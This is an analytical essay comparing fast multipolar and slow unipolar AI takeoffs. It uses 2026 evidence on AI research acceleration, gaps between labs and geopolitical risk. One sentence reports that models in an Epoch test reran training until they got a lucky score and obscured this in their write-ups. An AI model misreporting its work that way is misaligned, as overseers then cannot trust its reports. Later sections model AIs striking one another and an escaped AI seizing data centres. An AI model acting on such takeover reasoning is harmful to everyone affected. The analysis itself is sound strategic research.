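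Deterrence can become more dangerous without failing completely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that states might put their nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert if they merely suspected that a rival could locate them. A country that was steadily falling behind might also let machines decide when to launch, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. A slow takeoff with one leader could therefore lead a frightened rival to automate its nuclear forces. Nuclear deterrence would not protect countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally.

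### Espionage and agreements

A rival that can steal the leader's AI has less need to go to war over it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which AI companies reach level two or three, while keeping out the most capable states requires level five. They conclude that a long lead would be hard to keep, although a thief also needs the skill and chips to use the stolen AI.

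However, if spies can steal a model, criminals may eventually get it too, and the leader can no longer control who uses it. Barnett and Scher see the same problem in proposals for countries to keep each other's AI in check by threatening sabotage. Security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for governments to watch and damage each other's projects.

Agreements could reduce the danger of war without making theft easier. Brundage suggests that countries verify each other's AI work partly by tracking advanced chips, since few companies can make them and large data centres are hard to hide. Past arms control agreements took years to negotiate and needed new research on verification. A ten-year takeoff allows time for that, but countries would need to have an agreement almost ready before a six-month takeoff began.

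Time alone doesn't make the leader's promises credible. Fearon's analysis suggests that a rising country can sometimes avoid war by giving up part of its new strength, as European powers did when they let rivals make compensating gains. In AI, that might mean sharing chips or letting other countries control supplies the leader can't replace. In the worked example, the leader would have to keep the rival's future share above 0.4.

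The follower would need to negotiate early. It can expect 0.4 from fighting when the ten-year decline begins, but only 0.25 after five years, when its share has fallen to 0.35. By then, the leader has much less reason to offer it a binding agreement.

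## Which case does AI in late 2026 resemble, and could it turn into the other?

AI in late 2026 looks more like the run-up to a fast takeoff shared by several labs than the early years of a slow one with a lasting leader. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released models of nearly equal ability, and AI has started to speed up AI research. But the takeoff probably hasn't begun, because people still lead most of that research. Outsiders also don't know how far apart the labs' unreleased models are.

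### How fast is AI improving?

METR, which tests AI models, measures progress by their *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, they would reach a working month of 170 hours in nine or ten months, and a working year of 2,000 hours in just under two years.

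The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At METR's estimated growth rate, an error of that size would shift the date of any milestone by about four months.

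The same proportional increase in the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This distorts the early part of the trend more than the recent part, since the best models passed 30 minutes long ago.

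It's less clear how much the trend reveals about work that a computer can't check. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where labs can easily train models on automatically checked answers.

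Data from inside the labs also suggest that benchmarks overstate how well AI does real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at AI's time horizon, the length of real tasks it completes 80 percent of the time. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The OpenAI gap is about five doublings, so AI's real work there would be 18 months behind the benchmark trend even if it improved at METR's pace. Naam found that it was improving much more slowly.

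### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 times or 3 times.

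The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so on these figures AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

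*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. That could mean Anthropic is pulling ahead, but METR suggests two other explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace also fits METR's data well. The distinction matters for forecasts because the gains from a faster pace keep accumulating, while a jump happens only once.

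Readers can't check the strongest evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. If that is right, the leading labs still have secrets worth copying, and their similar scores don't mean they know the same things.

Faster research also doesn't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating once AI does all of it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback into three steps:

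1. More capable AI does more of the work of research.
2. That extra work increases the total research effort, unless labs lack the computing power to test their ideas.
3. The extra effort produces more capable AI.

The METR report has made Davidson much more confident that full automation will come soon, but only slightly more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow. If waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten took up two-thirds of a project's time, even instant thinking and coding would make the project only 1.5 times as fast. A 1.7-fold speed-up rules that out. But if waiting takes up one-third, the limit is threefold, and labs could still run into it.

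### Do the forecasts point to a fast takeoff?

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Previously, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI by November 2026 was less than 4 percent.

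They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the gains in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Keep only simulated futures in which AI already speeds up progress 1.7 times | February 2027 (median) |

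The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them rely on the same estimates of Anthropic's progress. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, these methods probably all give dates that are too early.

Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that happened, and a superhuman AI researcher had arrived in mid-2027, the two milestones would be at most about six months apart. The project sets a higher bar for superintelligence, so the forecast is consistent with a fast takeoff but doesn't give its full length.

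Epoch AI's test in October points the other way. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In the human method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper or had internet access, and each got 3,000 hours of computing time on an AI chip.

On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15 percent. Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups obscured this. Two newer models had probably seen the paper during training and still didn't match its result, which suggests that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck,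 as well as coming up with them.

This was one task, and the models that had to invent a method from scratch are no longer the newest. The result is also compatible with METR's, because AI can double the pace of research by writing code and running experiments for people who choose the ideas. To run a takeoff without those people, AI would have to choose good ideas itself.

### How close are the leading labs?

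Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have similar scores on public tests. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on Epoch AI's index in October, and that Gemini 4 Argon brought Google closer to the top than it had been since February. According to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI have since taken the top places. Hong tested both on Epoch AI's own work, and neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

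These comparisons are in points, but *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how many days the best downloadable models are behind closed ones. It takes a downloadable model's score and finds when a closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

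The lag depends on the model, the date and the ability being measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day for every day without a better Chinese release. A Mozilla report puts Chinese models four months behind overall, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In cybersecurity, Barry calculates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best downloadable model, China's GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind.

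The field is therefore multipolar across labs, though among countries the United States leads China by a matter of months. At METR's doubling time, a three-month lag would give the leader a time horizon 1.8 times as long as the follower's, and a lag of six and a half months would make it 3.5 times as long. Neither lead is nearly large enough for the leader to ignore the follower. China could be closer than these figures imply, since its developers may have better models that they haven't released. It could also be further behind in practice, because American companies have more chips to run their models on.

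### What public releases can hide

A released model shows what a lab could do some time before the release. METR (2026) recorded its observations on a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November, almost seven weeks later. Raschka likewise notes that labs may have reached the scores in his chart earlier with private models.

Suppose two labs release equally good models on the same day, but one finished its model two months earlier and the other six months earlier. The public would see a tie, although the second lab was four months ahead. At the pace METR measured, the second lab's newest internal model would have a time horizon more than twice as long as the first lab's.

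A lab can also look further behind than it is if it holds back a model for safety reasons, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. And a lab with twice as many chips as its rival could do far more research with a model that is no better, because companies may run their own AIs with much more computing power than the public does. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that they use 10,000 times as much.

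### Is anyone building a lasting lead?

In RAND's model, a leader can keep pulling away if its income buys enough hardware and its better AI brings in more income. Parts of this loop are now visible at Anthropic. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, and it has committed about $895 billion to future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Those commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate.

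OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The difference in revenue between OpenAI and Anthropic is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI doesn't.

These figures don't yet show a durable lead. A year earlier, OpenAI's revenue was more than twice Anthropic's, so the order reversed within 12 months. In the third quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million and OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so neither company pays for its expansion out of profits. Investors who cover such losses can also finance a follower, which makes the loop weaker than it would be if only the leader could afford more chips. Huge spending commitments could also ruin a leader whose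 growth slowed.

Cheaper rivals could break the loop at another point. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) attribute Anthropic's growth to coding and work by AI agents, and think that GLM-5.3 and another Chinese model, Kimi K3, can do many of the same tasks. If customers decide that a model three months behind is good enough, the leader may keep its technical lead without earning much from it.

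There is one modest sign that Anthropic's lead may persist. Its models were the first public ones to reach the scores Raschka used for both Ergo and Kimi, in June and September, and it still led his chart in December. Six months is a long time to lead this industry, but it is very short compared with a slow takeoff.

### When is a small lead enough?

The causal models in *The Polarity Problem* show how a lead of weeks could either decide the outcome or make no difference. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine a contest between two AIs, which the first wins if its attack time (A) is less than the second's lag time (L) plus the second's defence time (D). The simplest model assumes that the first AI attacks as soon as it can. Because the lag counts against the defender, the second AI loses even if it can prepare a defence exactly as fast as the first can prepare an attack.

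Nobody knows these three times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work with probabilities. The first AI is certain to win if either the defence time or the lag is longer than the attack time. In their example, someone who expects the lag to last months and an attack to take days gives a 92 percent chance that at least one of these conditions holds. The chance of a single winner could be higher, because the lag and defence time can add up to more than the attack time even if neither does alone. The first AI still wins, for instance, if an attack takes 10 days, the lag is 7 days and defence takes 5.

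Different numbers can reverse the result. If the lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 days and the defence 3 days, each with a little uncertainty, the chance of a single winner is 0.3 percent.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect attack to be faster than defence when both sides have invested little. Suppose a defender's software has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random. The chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found is only 1 percent. If the defender invests enough to find 99 of the flaws, the chance rises to 99 percent. They also expect the lag to shrink as more projects join the race.

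A later version of their model lets the second AI attack too. It succeeds only if

A + L < D,

because it has to make up its lag before the leader finishes a defence. With an attack time of 6 days and a defence time of 10, a follower that is 60 days behind has no chance. A follower 3 days behind could win, since 9 is less than 10. The leader could also win by attacking, since 6 is less than 13. Near parity can therefore give both sides a reason to strike first. But attacking instead of defending leaves the follower exposed if the leader attacks, and the two might prefer to reach an agreement. If they could make it unbreakable, several AIs might end up acting as one.

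Takeoff time cancels out of these formulas, but speed can still matter by changing the attack time, the lag and the defence time. Suppose an attack takes 60 days, the lag is 21 days and a defence takes 10. The second AI survives, because 60 is more than 31. If everything becomes ten times as fast, the attack takes 6 days against a total of 3.1 for the lag and defence, so the second AI survives again. But if the lag stays at 21 days while attack and defence speed up, the first AI wins, because 6 is less than 22. So the three-week lead that hardly matters today could be decisive in a fast takeoff if copying doesn't speed up along with research.

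### How could one case turn into the other?

If one lab pulled ahead during a fast takeoff, the result would be a fast unipolar takeoff, the traditional pairing. A fast multipolar takeoff would become a slow unipolar one only if progress also slowed. The compute bottleneck that Davidson describes could cause this shift. Several labs might advance quickly together through better software until they ran short of computing power, and then whoever could build the most chips and power stations would pull further ahead each year. A winner might also slow progress on purpose once it no longer feared its rivals.

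A merger could break the near parity between labs without any technical advance. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI has estimated, doubling a lab's computing power is equivalent to about 3.6 months of progress. Two equal labs that combined their chips could gain a lead of roughly that length over a third lab of the same size. A government that nationalised three equal labs and pooled their resources would gain almost six months over a rival the size of one of them. These figures leave out the time needed to combine staff and systems, which might exceed the time gained.

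Nationalisation would reduce the three leading labs in the United States to one project, but it might hardly change the gap between the United States and China. That gap could even shrink if the government slowed the project down or drove researchers away. If a lab's owners, a head of state or an escaped AI seized a competitor's data centres, capability could concentrate even faster, because the competitor would lose the same chips that the winner gained.

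A single leader can lose its position in several ways too:

- Theft. Lifland and colleagues think China will probably be able to steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher if a lab builds one soon, and perhaps the finished model. A stolen model goes out of date, but a stolen method helps the thief train the next one, provided it has enough chips.
- Imitation. Followers can copy what a leader sells or publishes, so a leader that needs revenue can't hide everything.
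- A new method. If a follower found a way to train equally good AI with a tenth of the computing power, it would gain the equivalent of a year's growth in effective compute.
- A coalition. If the leader has 50 percent of the world's AI chips and two followers have 25 percent each, the followers could match it, but only by sharing their research as well as their hardware.

A leader could also choose to pause. Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause. If only the leader did, and its followers relied on copying as heavily as in Gan's main case, they would take about six months to close a three-month lead.

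A new method or a theft could also turn a slow unipolar takeoff into a fast multipolar one. For example, a country might lead for years because it owns the most factories, until someone discovers a much more efficient way to train AI. If the method spread quickly and worked on chips that many labs already had, those labs could all speed up at once.

### How much power does an actor need to start with?

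How likely one of several roughly equal competitors is to become dominant depends partly on how much of the world it must control first. Economic reasoning suggests that to outcompete everyone else, a project needs a substantial fraction of whatever matters most, such as world output or the world's AI chips. No lab is close on output. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, annualized, would be less than a tenth of 1 percent of world output.

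History suggests that a small group may need few resources at the start to gain great power. In 1920, Hitler had a tiny share of the world's wealth and followers, and his opponents were ahead by every economic measure. By 1940, he ruled much of Europe and had started a war that would kill tens of millions.

These two intuitions conflict less than they seem to. Hitler took over Germany's existing economy rather than building a rival to it, and a coalition with far greater resources then defeated him. So a small group can gain enormous power by capturing a large institution, but keeping that power against the rest of the world still seems to take a large share of the world's resources. The example is also selected for its success, since thousands of equally small movements failed.

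For AI, this makes an actor's share of output a poor warning sign. A lab with a tiny share of world output might still run a large part of the world's AI, which could matter more if AI did most skilled work. The lab might also gain control of its government. Either could end an even balance of power long before any company looked large in economic statistics.

### What would tell the cases apart?

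Some observations would reveal more about speed and others more about concentration.

| What to watch | Fast takeoff shared by several labs | Slow takeoff with one leader |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's test of inventing new methods | AI soon matches human researchers | AI takes years to match them |
| AI's horizon on real work inside labs | Rises to meet the benchmark trend | Stays far below it |
| Speed-up from AI inside each lab | Large and similar at several labs | Modest, and largest at the leader |
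| Followers' time lag | Shrinks as progress accelerates | Stays the same or grows for years |
| Shares of AI chips and revenue | Several labs remain close, or trade places | One actor's share keeps rising |
| Time between finishing and releasing a model | Short and similar at the leading labs | Grows longer at the leader |

Mixed results would point to one of the traditional pairings. If AI soon matched human researchers but only one lab had a large speed-up, a fast takeoff with a single winner would be most likely. If AI took years to match them and other labs kept up with the leader, the most likely outcome would be a slow takeoff with many contenders.

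The third row would be the most informative but is the hardest for outsiders to observe. METR has published an assessment of this kind for Anthropic. Running the same tests on the same date, with similar access to OpenAI, Google and a leading Chinese developer, would show whether the labs are as close internally as they appear publicly. Labs have a reason to refuse, because evidence of a lead could help rivals close it.
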